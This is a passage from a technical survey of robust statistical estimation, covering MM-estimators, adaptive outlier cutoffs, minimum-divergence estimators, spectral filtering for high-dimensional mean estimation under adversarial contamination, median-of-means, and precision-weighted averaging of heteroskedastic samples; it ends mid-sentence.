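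The S-estimator's error shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), but one constant controls both its efficiency and its breakdown point. *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler, 2007) reports that, with Tukey's biweight loss, the efficiency is 28.7% at a 50% breakdown point, and raising the efficiency to 95% lowers the breakdown point to 12%.

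Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, separated the two properties with a three-stage procedure, the MM-estimator:

1. Compute a robust first fit with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate. It need not be efficient.
2. Estimate σ robustly from the residuals of this fit, and keep that value from now on.
3. Starting from the first fit, look for coefficients with a lower average loss, using a ρ with a wider cutoff.

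The wider cutoff lets the final fit use more of the information in moderately large residuals. With the biweight, a cutoff of 3.44σ gives 85% efficiency and one of 4.68σ gives 95%. The breakdown point remains 50% because the third stage accepts only a fit with a lower average loss than the first fit. The first fit's average loss is at most 1/2, since the wider ρ is nowhere higher than the one used to estimate σ. A fit arbitrarily far away would give nearly every clean sample a loss of 1, so with a clean majority its average loss would exceed 1/2 and the third stage would reject it.

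The drawback is a larger bias at contamination fractions below 50%. At 10% contamination, Berrendero and colleagues' formulas give a maximum bias of 0.88 for the S-estimate and 1.25 for the 95% efficient MM-estimate. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) recommends 85% efficiency because the maximum bias is then the same as the S-estimate's, but Berrendero and colleagues' formula gives about 1.0 at that efficiency. The formula assumes that the third stage finds the global minimum of the loss, whereas a search that starts at the S-estimate will often stop at a local minimum near it.

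The S-estimate is less efficient than its robustness requires. Berrendero and colleagues constructed a constrained M-estimate, which adds a penalty on the estimated σ to the loss. Its efficiency is 61.1%, compared with 28.7% for the S-estimate, and its maximum bias never exceeds the S-estimate's. Using the S-estimate on normal data therefore gives up more than half of the attainable precision without reducing the maximum bias.

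MM-estimators remain popular, and *Multivariate MM-estimators with auxiliary Scale for Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices* (2025) extends them to data with several correlated measurements per subject while keeping the highest possible breakdown point. But any fixed cutoff in the third stage keeps the efficiency below 100%.

### Letting the data set the cutoff

Gervini and Yohai's estimator also deletes outliers and then runs least squares, but it deletes only the number of samples that the normal distribution can't account for. It has five steps.

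1. Compute a robust first fit and a robust estimate of σ.
2. Divide the residuals by that estimate and take absolute values, |rᵢ|.
3. Estimate the excess of large residuals. If F⁺(t) is the probability that a standard normal value lies within t of zero, and Fₙ⁺(t) is the share of samples with |rᵢ| ≤ t, the excess dₙ is the largest value of F⁺(t) − Fₙ⁺(t) over all t ≥ 2.5, or zero if the difference is never positive.
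4. Set the cutoff tₙ at the smallest t for which Fₙ⁺(t) ≥ 1 − dₙ, so that roughly a share dₙ of the samples lies beyond it.
5. Delete the samples with |rᵢ| ≥ tₙ and run least squares on the rest.

Suppose a dataset has 950 clean samples and 50 corrupted ones whose standardised residuals are about 6. Under a normal distribution, practically all samples would have residuals smaller than a value just below 6, but only 95% do. The excess is 0.05, so the rule deletes the 50 corrupted samples. A fixed cutoff at 2.5 would also delete about 12 clean ones.

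On clean data, Fₙ⁺ approaches F⁺ as n grows, so dₙ shrinks to zero and the cutoff rises without limit. With 1,000 clean samples, about 12 lie beyond 2.5, and chance typically produces an excess of about three, which puts the cutoff near 3. With 100,000, about 1,240 lie beyond 2.5 and the excess is typically around 30, which puts the cutoff near 3.6. The share of the first fit's error that remains falls from 9% at a cutoff of 2.5 to 2.7% at 3 and 0.4% at 3.6. In the limit, the estimator has the same variance as least squares, even if it starts from least median of squares.

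The cutoff stays bounded under contamination. If a share ε of the samples has very large residuals, then at any large t below them F⁺(t) is almost 1 and Fₙ⁺(t) is at most 1 − ε. The excess is therefore at least about ε, and the rule deletes that share of the samples, largest residuals first. An adversary cannot raise the cutoff by making the corrupted residuals larger, because this can only increase the excess. Corrupted samples escape deletion only if their residuals from the first fit are moderate, or if there are no more of them than expected in the tail of a normal distribution. Gervini and Yohai prove that the breakdown point in large samples is at least as high as that of the first fit.

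They also computed the maximum bias when all the corrupted samples sit at one point. They compared the new estimator with least median of squares and with a τ-estimator, which also combines a 50% breakdown point with 95% efficiency. At 10% contamination the biases were 0.83 for least median of squares, 0.85 for the new estimator and 0.95 for the τ-estimator. At 20% they were 1.52, 1.56 and 1.62. A fixed cutoff at 2.5 gave the same values as the adaptive one to two decimal places.

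The efficiencies on clean normal data come from 1,000 simulated datasets of each size, with an intercept and one slope.

| Method | 20 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least median of squares | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| … then fixed cutoff | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| … then adaptive cutoff | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| S-estimate | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| … then fixed cutoff | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
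| … then adaptive cutoff | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

### Is robustness then free?

With normal noise and unlimited data, the adaptive cutoff removes the entire loss of efficiency and adds only about 0.02 to the maximum bias at 10% contamination. But the second fit does not reduce the first fit's bias of 0.83.

Full efficiency also depends on the shape of the noise. If clean noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution, it produces an excess of large residuals even without corruption, and the rule keeps deleting clean samples however large n becomes. Gervini and Yohai tested this using Student noise with three degrees of freedom. When the method started from the S-estimate, its efficiency relative to maximum likelihood levelled off at about 0.90, the same as with the fixed cutoff. This was still much better than least squares, which had an efficiency of about 0.5.

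Because the cutoff rises in a large, nearly clean dataset, a few corrupted samples can lie just below it and affect the estimate more than any sample could under a cutoff of 2.5. As ε approaches zero, one sample can affect the estimate as much as it can affect least squares, where its effect is unbounded. Gervini and Yohai reply that a bound on one sample's effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, since some methods that have one break down easily when there are many coefficients. This seems right for gross errors, but it does little to address the risk from a few carefully placed samples.

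In a simulation with 50 samples, Gervini and Yohai replaced five with identical high-leverage outliers and varied their position to find the worst case. The mean squared error was 0.35 for the S-estimate, 0.26 after the fixed cutoff, and 0.25 after the adaptive cutoff. Least squares on 50 clean samples would have an error of about 0.04, so both cutoffs lost most of the accuracy that clean data would allow. On three real datasets and one artificial one, all with influential outliers, the two cutoffs deleted the same samples. The adaptive cutoff has an advantage only on clean or nearly clean data, and the advantage is noticeable only from about 100 samples.

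### Small samples

In Gervini and Yohai's own simulations with five coefficients and 20 samples, the efficiency was only 0.23, so the 20 samples were worth about five. The efficiency did not exceed 0.9 until there were 500 samples.

Ricardo Maronna and Yohai later took up this weakness in *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (2013). They argue that only efficiency at the actual sample size matters in practice. They add that a 50% breakdown point does not make an estimator highly robust, because its error at a smaller ε may still be enormous. They prefer to judge robustness by the largest mean squared error at a given ε.

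Their own estimator starts from an MM-estimate with 85% efficiency and moves it towards least squares by a limited distance. If β̂₀ is the MM-estimate and β̂_LS the least-squares fit, the result is

β̂ = tβ̂_LS + (1−t)β̂₀, with t = min(1, √(δ/d)),

where d is the squared distance between the two fits, measured by how much their predictions differ in units of σ, and δ is 0.3p/n. When the fits are close, there is no sign of harmful corruption and the estimate is simply least squares. When they are far apart, the estimate stays within √δ of the robust fit. With five predictors and 100 samples, √δ is 0.12, so corrupted samples can add only that much to the MM-estimate's error.

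The comparison below uses five predictors and an intercept. Each efficiency is the lowest across five distributions of the predictors. The error columns give the largest mean squared error across a range of outlier positions when identical high-leverage outliers replace part of the data. The fourth method, which Howard Bondell and Leonard Stefanski published in 2013, also has the maximum breakdown point.

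| Method | Efficiency, n = 25 | Efficiency, n = 100 | Worst error, 10% corrupted, n = 100 | Worst error, 20% corrupted, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-estimate | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 3.17 |
| MM-estimate, 85% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 2.23 |
| Gervini and Yohai | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.11 |
| Bondell and Stefanski | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 7.12 |
| Maronna and Yohai | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 2.03 |

At 25 samples, Gervini and Yohai's estimator has an efficiency of 0.66, about the same as the MM-estimate's, instead of the theoretical 1. Bondell and Stefanski's estimator is nearly fully efficient, but its worst error is more than three times as large, even though both have the same breakdown point. Maronna and Yohai's method has an efficiency of 0.84 at 25 samples and 0.98 at 100, and its worst error is slightly lower than that of every other method in the table.

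This is good evidence that the older methods wasted clean data without gaining protection. It doesn't guarantee robustness against an adversary, because the outliers always had the same x and only their slope varied. The method also still struggles with heavy contamination in small samples. With 20% corruption and 25 data points, its worst error was 7.3, compared with 8.5 for Gervini and Yohai's method.

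### A trade-off curve for minimum-divergence estimators

Outside regression with normal noise, a learner can use minimum-divergence estimation, which chooses the parameters that bring the model's density f closest to the data by some measure of discrepancy. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives maximum likelihood. Some other measures weight each sample by a power of its density, f(xᵢ)^α, so that improbable samples count for less. For the mean of normal data with α = 0.5, a sample three standard deviations from the centre gets about a tenth of the weight of one there, and the efficiency is 84%.

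Many such divergences exist, and people have mostly chosen among them by habit or convenience. Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, look for the best one in a large family described by two numbers, α and β, and an increasing function ψ. When β = 1, the estimate minimises

ψ(∫f^(α+1)) / (α+1) − ψ(average of f(xᵢ)^α) / α.

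The learner first chooses α, β and a required breakdown point ε*. Roy and colleagues then ask which ψ gives the lowest worst-case variance on clean data. Their answer is ψ(x) = (x^φ − 1)/φ, with

φ* = −log(1 + β/α) / (β log(1−ε*)).

The formula does not involve the model or the corrupted samples. For power functions, the condition that guarantees the breakdown point reduces to (1−ε*)^(βφ) ≥ α/(α+β), which puts an upper limit on φ. In Roy and colleagues' variance formula, a larger φ never increases the variance, so the best choice is the upper limit. With α = β = 1, φ* is 1 for a breakdown point of 50%, 1.61 for 35% and 2.41 for 25%. Repeating the calculation for every ε* gives a trade-off curve of the lowest variance available at each breakdown point. Roy and colleagues plot this curve for the scale of an exponential distribution and compare it with the curves of several older divergences.

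They also tested the formula on the scale of a gamma distribution with shape 2, where the lowest attainable value of n times the variance is 0.5. With α = β = 1 and φ = 1, n times the variance is 0.80, an efficiency of 62%. For φ = 1.61 they report 0.61, which would be an efficiency of 83%.

That gain is overstated. The same table contains variances as low as 0.047, far below the theoretical minimum of 0.5. The variance formula treats the slope of ψ at the average of f(xᵢ)^α as a constant, but that average varies between datasets. Roy and colleagues' separate formula for the effect of a single added sample includes this variation and implies a variance of 0.75, so efficiency rises from 62% to 67%. With this correction, increasing φ stops helping at about 6.5, where the variance is 0.67. In this example, φ* is therefore not the best choice when the required breakdown point is below about 10%.

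The breakdown guarantee assumes that the corrupted samples move completely away from the clean ones, and it doesn't bound the bias from corrupted samples that stay close. In the gamma experiment, the version with φ = 1 broke down at 35% contamination, although the formula gives a breakdown point of 50%.

For the mean of normal data, the variance depends only on α and β, not φ. The optimum applies to one family of estimators with α and β already chosen, so the curve does not limit what other methods can achieve. For regression with normal noise, Gervini and Yohai's estimator, which is outside the family, has a 50% breakdown point and approaches full efficiency as the sample grows. Within the family, the estimator with α = β = 1/2, which minimises the Hellinger distance, is also fully efficient with a 50% breakdown point in some settings. But for continuous data it first requires an estimate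 of the whole density, and the amount of data needed for this grows rapidly with the number of variables.

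## Estimating a mean in many dimensions with adversarial outliers

When the unknown mean is a vector of d numbers, corrupted samples can shift an estimate far even if each one looks ordinary. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either had error that grew with d or took time that grew exponentially with d. Newer methods detect corruption by its effect on the covariance of the whole dataset. If they detect none, they return the ordinary mean and waste no clean data.

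Suppose the clean samples are normal vectors whose d coordinates are independent and have standard deviation 1. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean μ. The mean of n clean samples has an error of about √(d/n), or about 0.01 for a million samples in 100 dimensions. The adversary may inspect all the samples and replace any εn of them.

### Outliers that look normal one at a time

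The obvious way to extend the median to many dimensions is to take it separately in each coordinate. With ε at 1%, one-sided contamination shifts the median of a single coordinate by 0.013. An adversary can cause this shift in all 100 coordinates at once by giving the same corrupted samples very large values in every coordinate. The estimate then moves by 0.013 × √100 = 0.13, which is thirteen times the clean error. In general, the error is of order ε√d. The coordinatewise median also has an efficiency of only 0.64 on clean data, the same as the ordinary median.

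*All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) shows with a simple example that deleting samples far from the centre doesn't solve the problem either. In 100 dimensions, a clean sample nearly always lies between 8 and 12 units from μ, because the small deviations in each coordinate add up to a distance of about √d = 10. Suppose the adversary puts every corrupted sample at μ + (1, 1, …, 1), which is exactly 10 units from μ. The corrupted samples are then about 14 units from a typical clean sample, the same as the typical distance between two clean samples. A rule that deletes everything more than 2√d from the centre keeps them all. Because they all lie in the same direction from μ, they shift the sample mean by ε√d, which is 0.1 when ε is 1%.

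The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples, can also have an error of order ε√d. Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median. A point's depth is the smallest share of the samples on either side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Its error is of order √(d/n) + ε, with no factor of √d on the ε. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and in 100 dimensions even a crude search that tried only two values per coordinate would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ directions. In 1997 Huber complained that the robust regression methods of the time could not even handle "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so".

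### The spectral filter

Two groups found a way out in 2016. They used the fact that a corrupted minority can't move the mean far without raising the variance in the direction of the shift. If a fraction ε of the samples sits at distance m from μ in one direction, the mean moves by εm and the variance in that direction changes from 1 to

(1−ε) + ε(1−ε)m².

A shift of b therefore adds about b²/ε to the variance. In the example above, with ε = 1% and m = 10, the variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is 1.98. In a million clean samples, chance would raise the largest variance in any direction to only about 1.02.

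Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe a filter based on this fact:

1. Delete samples that are impossibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining samples.
3. Find the direction v with the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance.
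4. If that variance is at most 1 + Cε log(1/ε), where C is a constant, stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, score each sample by its distance from the mean along v, and find a cutoff with many more samples beyond it than a normal distribution allows.
6. Delete the samples beyond the cutoff and go back to step 2.

A standard eigenvector computation quickly finds the worst direction, so the filter doesn't have to search through directions. In the example, the clean samples scatter along v with standard deviation 1, while the corrupted ones are all ten units out. A cutoff at 5 deletes all 10,000 corrupted samples and on average less than one clean sample. The mean of the remaining 990,000 has an error of 0.01005, compared with 0.01 for a million clean samples.

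If the dataset is entirely clean, the filter stops the first time it reaches step 4 and returns the mean of all the samples, which has an efficiency of 1. In this respect it resembles Gervini and Yohai's adaptive cutoff in regression.

### Why it deletes more corrupted samples than clean ones

The proof compares how many clean samples and how many remaining samples lie far from the mean. Along any direction, a fraction of at most about 2e^(−T²/2) of the clean samples lie more than T from μ. The filter chooses a T for which a fraction of more than 8e^(−T²/2) of the remaining samples lie beyond a cutoff slightly larger than T. The cutoff is larger because corruption has also shifted the mean from which the filter measures distances. At least half of the original n samples remain, so each round deletes at least 4e^(−T²/2)·n samples, of which at most 2e^(−T²/2)·n are clean. At least half of the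 deleted samples are therefore corrupted, and a small allowance for chance in the full proof makes them the majority.

Such a T always exists when the variance exceeds the limit in step 4. If no such T existed, the tails of the whole dataset would be nearly as thin as a normal distribution's. A corrupted fraction ε could then add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance, and the filter would already have stopped.

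Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a version for clean data with bounded variance but no known tail shape. It sets the cutoff at Z times the largest distance along v, where Z is drawn at random between 0 and 1 with density 2z. The probability of deleting a sample is then proportional to its squared distance, which is its contribution to the variance. This version deletes samples only when the variance along v is above 9. Clean samples then contribute at most about a quarter of the total, so on average it deletes at least two corrupted samples for every clean one. An unlucky draw can delete many clean samples, but the proof shows that with probability at least 5/6 the loss never exceeds 9εn samples, or 9% of the data when ε = 1%.

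### Corruption that the filter leaves in place

An adversary who knows the filter will put the corrupted samples closer to the mean. With ε = 1% and C = 1, the filter stops once the variance is at most 1.046. Corrupted samples three standard deviations out in one direction raise the variance to 1.08, so the filter continues. At two standard deviations they raise it only to 1.03, so the filter stops and returns a mean that is off by 0.02, twice the clean error. Deleting these samples would also remove too many clean ones, since about 45,000 clean samples lie at least as far out along that direction, compared with 10,000 corrupted ones.

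The adversary can do better by choosing which clean samples to replace. Removing the lowest 1% of values along some direction lowers the variance, so the adversary can add outliers on the other side without raising it above its original level. If these outliers lie 2.68 standard deviations above the centre, the mean moves by 0.053 and the variance is 0.997. The filter can't detect the attack from the covariance matrix, and its error is five times the clean error. The median along that direction would have moved by only 0.025.

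### The first experiments

The 2016 algorithms were too slow and needed too many samples for practical use. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that a direct implementation often deleted no outliers because its thresholds were so cautious. They changed the filter to measure distances from the median along v, and they adjusted the cutoff by trial and error until the filter deleted between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data.

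Their main test used ε = 10%, between 100 and 400 dimensions, and 1,000 samples per dimension. The clean samples were normal with mean 1 in every coordinate. Half of the corrupted samples had random zeros and ones as coordinates. The other half had 0 or 12 in the first coordinate, −2 or 0 in the second and zeros elsewhere. The researchers designed this noise so that no simple rule could pick out the corrupted samples one by one.

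With these settings, the mean of the clean samples has an error of about 0.033, whatever the number of dimensions. The corrupted samples shift the mean of the full dataset by 0.79 in 100 dimensions and by 1.52 in 400. The errors of simple pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC (which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best) also grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost identical to that of the clean samples' mean. The 2016 method of Lai, Rao and Vempala had the next-lowest error.

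In a second test, they estimated the covariance matrix in up to 100 dimensions with 5% of the samples corrupted. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 higher than the error of an estimate from only the clean samples. The excess error of Lai and colleagues' method was between 0.1 and 2.

These results show that the filter wasted almost no clean data against noise of this kind, but they do not measure its worst-case error. At ε = 10%, the one-dimensional bias floor alone is 0.14, four times the clean error in the main test, so no method could have come this close to the clean error against the most harmful noise. The filter was also given the true ε and the clean covariance.

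A test on real data revealed a different problem. Earlier research had found that the two main directions of variation in the genes of 1,387 Europeans reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding corrupted samples destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine samples, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four samples, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. But those four were the only information about Turkey, so if the goal is to describe all of Europe, losing them matters much more than losing four at random.

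### Which methods reach the optimal rate

No estimator can have a worst-case error of smaller order than √(d/n) + ε. The Tukey median reaches this rate. If the coordinates have unequal variances, d can be replaced by a smaller number called the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance in any direction. With one variance of 1 and 99 of 0.01, the effective rank is about 2. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, proved that the optimal rate is still attainable with the effective rank in place of d. Their estimator computes a smoothed median in every direction and picks the point that agrees best with all of them, which again takes time exponential in d.

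The filter runs in polynomial time and has an error of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε). The extra factor of √log(1/ε) comes from the limit in step 4, since outliers that shift the mean by b add b²/ε to the variance, and the filter can miss them if this is below ε log(1/ε). The method of Lai and colleagues has √log d in place of √log(1/ε). At ε = 1% and d = 100, both factors are about 2.1.

Dalalyan and Minasyan designed a polynomial-time estimator that has the same rate as the filter and is efficient in the limit. It starts from the geometric median. Each round then chooses the sample weights that minimize the largest excess variance around the current estimate, with no weight above 1/(n(1−ε)), and takes the weighted mean as the new estimate. At ε = 1%, each round reduces the remaining influence of the starting point about tenfold, and by their formula four rounds are enough in 100 dimensions.

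Dalalyan and Minasyan prove that this estimator becomes as precise as the mean of the clean data, including the constant factor, if ε√log(1/ε) shrinks faster than √(d/n). The guarantee is weak for samples of realistic size. With a million samples in 100 dimensions and ε = 1%, the main part of the bound is 0.85, compared with a clean error of 0.01, although they describe their explicit constants as not excessively large. The actual error is probably far smaller, but the proof doesn't establish this.

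### How many corrupted samples cost nothing

When the corrupted fraction ε is below √(d/n), corruption adds no more to the optimal error rate than sampling error does. The limit is εn = √(dn) corrupted samples. For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that is 10,000 samples, or 1% of the data, ignoring constant factors.

The limit is higher than in one dimension, where it would be √n = 1,000 samples, because the clean error in 100 dimensions combines 100 errors of about 0.001 each. The adversary's shift matters only when it is comparable to their combined size. The tolerated fraction falls as the dataset grows. With 100 million samples, the limit is 100,000, or 0.1%.

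| Method or assumption | Error from corruption | At ε = 1%, d = 100 | Corrupted samples per million before it exceeds √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey median, smoothed median | ε | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| Spectral filter, reweighted mean | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 4,300 |
| Coordinatewise or geometric median | ε√d | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Best possible if only the variance is bounded | √ε | 0.10 | 100 |

Corrupted samples can more than double the mean squared error without changing its order of magnitude. Suppose an estimator had the random error of the clean mean and the smallest possible worst-case bias, which is about 1.25ε for small ε. With 10,000 corrupted samples in the million, the bias would be 0.0125 and the mean squared error 2.6 times that of the clean mean. The estimate would be about as accurate as the mean of 390,000 clean samples. Keeping the loss to 1% of the effective sample size would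 require fewer than about 800 corrupted samples.

### Median-of-means

Many clean distributions have heavier tails than the normal. If we assume only that the variance is finite, the ordinary mean can occasionally be far off even without corruption. An error bound that fails for at most one dataset in a million then has to be 1,000 times σ/√n, compared with about 5 times for normal data.

Median-of-means largely removes this difference. The learner splits the samples at random into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. An extreme value or a corrupted sample spoils only its own block, so the method tolerates corruption as long as the adversary can spoil fewer than half of the blocks. On clean normal data with many blocks, its efficiency is 0.64, the same as the median's, because the block averages are also normal.

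de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out how well the method does in one dimension against an adversary who replaces samples. The table gives the error that remains with unlimited data, without constants.

| Clean distribution | Best possible | Median-of-means | Both at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(1/3) | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 and 0.22 |
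| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, possibly skewed | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) | 0.021 and 0.046 |
| Symmetric, such as the normal | ε | ε | 0.010 and 0.010 |

The method falls short for light-tailed distributions because they can be skewed. The median of averages of m skewed samples differs from the mean by about σ/m, so larger blocks reduce this error. But larger blocks are also fewer, so the adversary can spoil a larger share of them, about εm. This moves the median by about εm × σ/√m = ε√m·σ. The two errors are equal when m = ε^(−2/3), and each is then ε^(2/3)σ. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no choice of k does better for some distributions with exponential tails. They support the same conclusion with simulations for tails as light as the normal's.

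The learner also has to choose k to suit the distribution. For heavy tails at ε = 1%, the recommended blocks have 40 to 50 samples, and the error then stays at order √ε even if the data are normal. The trimmed mean needs no such adjustment and is optimal for light tails, though it misses the best rate for normal data by a factor of √log(1/ε). However, the median-of-means guarantee holds up to 40% corruption, compared with 13% in the existing analysis of the trimmed mean.

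A learner can average the samples in blocks and then run the spectral filter on the averages. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved that this achieves the best possible error rate for data with bounded variance, including in how the error depends on the probability of failure. It was the first polynomial-time method to do so against an adversary who can replace samples. They also found that filtering the raw samples is nearly as good, since it increases the √(d/n) term by a factor of at most √log d. On normally distributed data, block averaging leaves an error of order √ε, while the plain filter achieves ε√log(1/ε). Block averaging therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the data are heavy-tailed and the probability of failure must be very low.

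### Missing information and limited computation

Some of these losses occur because the data don't determine the mean. If we assume only that the variance is bounded, 1% of the samples at ten standard deviations could be corruption or a real part of the distribution. Including them shifts the mean by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is √ε for ε = 0.01.

For distributions with tails no heavier than the normal's, the factor √log(1/ε) is also unavoidable, because a cluster of clean points could lie about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out on one side and look exactly like corruption. If the clean data are known to be exactly normal, such a cluster is ruled out, and the Tukey median achieves an error of order ε without the extra factor. The filter's additional error on normal data is therefore due to limited computation.

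There is strong evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid this loss, but it is limited to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of chosen functions over the samples. Most known methods for this problem, including the filter, are of this kind. The loss also depends on the adversary's ability to replace clean samples. Dalalyan and Minasyan point to a filtering algorithm that reaches ε under a slightly weaker form of corruption.

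The error floor can disappear when the adversary is more restricted. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies corrupted samples that have the same noise as clean ones but different centres. For suitable noise distributions, the estimate can then converge to the true mean as the dataset grows.

Requiring efficient computation loses more accuracy when the learner doesn't know the clean covariance. High variance along v could then come from corruption or be normal for the clean data, and the filter can't distinguish the two. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses methods that downweight samples instead of deleting them. Each step finds the top eigenvector, reduces the weights of samples with high scores and caps each weight. If the clean data have p finite moments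 and the covariance is known, or is the same in every direction, the error from corruption is of the optimal order ε^(1−1/p), and the learner doesn't need to know p. With four moments and ε = 1%, ε^(1−1/p) is about 0.03.

With an arbitrary unknown covariance, the error rises to √ε, or 0.1 for ε = 1%, although the data contain enough information for an error of 0.03. Results on statistical query algorithms suggest that no fast method can do better unless the number of samples grows at least with d². For normal data, the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs about d/ε² samples to estimate the mean when the covariance is known, and about d²/ε² to estimate the covariance. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, that is one million and 100 million samples, respectively, ignoring logarithmic factors.

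The downweighting methods also need ε to be below one third. Above that, the search can end at weights that are arbitrarily far from the best ones, and Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in their simulations. When most of the data are corrupted, a learner needs outside information, such as a trusted set of data.

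## Samples that share a truth but differ in noise

A learner can succeed even when most samples are bad, as long as they are noisy and not corrupted. Every sample then has the same mean μ, and only the variances differ. This noise adds no systematic error, so the estimate can converge to μ even if 99% of the samples are nearly useless. The speed of convergence depends on how well the learner can tell the precise samples from the noisy ones.

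### Weighting by precision

Suppose sample i is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the learner knows every σᵢ. A weighted average whose weights wᵢ sum to 1 is unbiased for any choice of weights. Its variance is

w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ².

Moving a little weight from sample j to sample i changes this variance in proportion to wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ². At the minimum no such move can help, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every sample. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ², and the standard error is

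1/√(Σ 1/σᵢ²).

Han, Shetty and Shkrob (2026), in *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation*, note that no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

Statisticians call 1/σᵢ² the precision of a sample. Precisions add up, so a reading with σ = 3 is worth a ninth of a reading with σ = 1. With 100 readings from a good thermometer (σ = 1) and 900 from a cheap one (σ = 3), an average weighted by precision is worth 200 good readings, half of them contributed by the cheap thermometer. Discarding the cheap readings leaves 100, and averaging all 1,000 with equal weights gives the equivalent of 122. The weights don't have to be exact, since a learner who wrongly believes the cheap thermometer has σ = 2 still gets the equivalent of 174.

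With the right weights, an extra sample never makes the estimate worse, however noisy it is. But in a plain average of 1,000 samples, a single sample with σ = 1,000,000 causes a typical error of 1,000.

### A few good samples among many noisy ones

Often the learner doesn't know the variances. In 2014 Chierichetti, Dasgupta, Kumar and Lattanzi considered users who each rate a product once, some with much better judgement than others. The learner cannot estimate each user's σ separately, because there are more unknowns than ratings.

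Liang and Yuan (2020) proposed a simple version of this problem in *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model*. Of n normal samples with the same mean, m have a standard deviation of at most 1. The other n − m may have any variances, and the learner doesn't know which samples are which. It is as if an adversary chose the variances but could not influence the values drawn. This resembles Huber's symmetric contamination, except that the good samples can be a tiny minority.

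Let n be 1,000,000 and m be 10,000. A learner who knew which samples were good could average them and get an error of about 1/√m = 0.01. Several standard methods do much worse without that knowledge.

The mean's error has no limit, just as with corrupted samples.

The median ignores how far away the noisy samples are, but they still affect the count on each side. With a million samples, chance typically puts about 500 too many on one side of μ, so the median moves past about 500 samples to even out the count. If the noisy samples are so spread out that almost none lie near μ, those 500 are nearly all good samples. There are about 4,000 good samples per unit of distance near the centre, so the median moves by about 0.125. Ignoring constants, its error is √n/m, or 0.1 here, where n is the total number of samples and m is the number of good ones. When m is below about √n, or 1,000, there are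 too few good samples to keep the median close to μ.

Clipping has the same weakness. Liang and Yuan analysed a method that, like Huber's estimator, repeatedly clips the samples and averages them, but halves the cutoff in stages until it is close to 1. Each noisy sample can then pull the estimate with a strength of at most about 1, but 990,000 of them pulling in random directions produce a net pull of about √n. The good samples pull back with a strength of about m per unit of error, so the error is again of order √n/m.

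A learner can also look for where the samples cluster most tightly. One method slides a window of fixed width along the data and returns the centre of the window with the most samples. Another returns the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains k samples. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) showed in *Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* that methods of this kind have a finite error bound however noisy the other samples are, even if only about log n samples are good.

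However, these methods waste information when all the samples are equally good. Their error then shrinks like n^(−1/3), for the same reason that the error of least median of squares does in regression. Suppose all million samples have σ = 1 and the window reaches one unit to each side of its centre. Moving the window 0.01 away from μ loses only 24 samples on average, but chance changes the count by about 70. The method can therefore locate μ only to within about 0.02, while the mean has a standard error of 0.001.

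Pensia and colleagues combined the median with a tight-cluster method, using the median to screen out distant samples. According to Liang and Yuan, this hybrid's error is also of order √n/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Balance finding

Compton and Valiant's *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances* (2023) kept the window but compared its two halves. If the window is centred on μ, both halves should contain about the same number of samples. In the example with a million equally good samples, moving the centre 0.01 away from μ makes the halves differ by about 3,100 samples. Chance produces a difference of about 830, so the imbalance is easy to detect. This difference grows in proportion to the shift, whereas the number of samples lost from the window grows with the square of the shift.

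Equal halves alone don't prove that the centre is right. Far from μ, where the noisy samples are spread evenly, any window looks balanced. Compton and Valiant therefore test whether the balance disappears when the window moves. For a candidate c, a half-width w and a shift Δ, the test has three steps:

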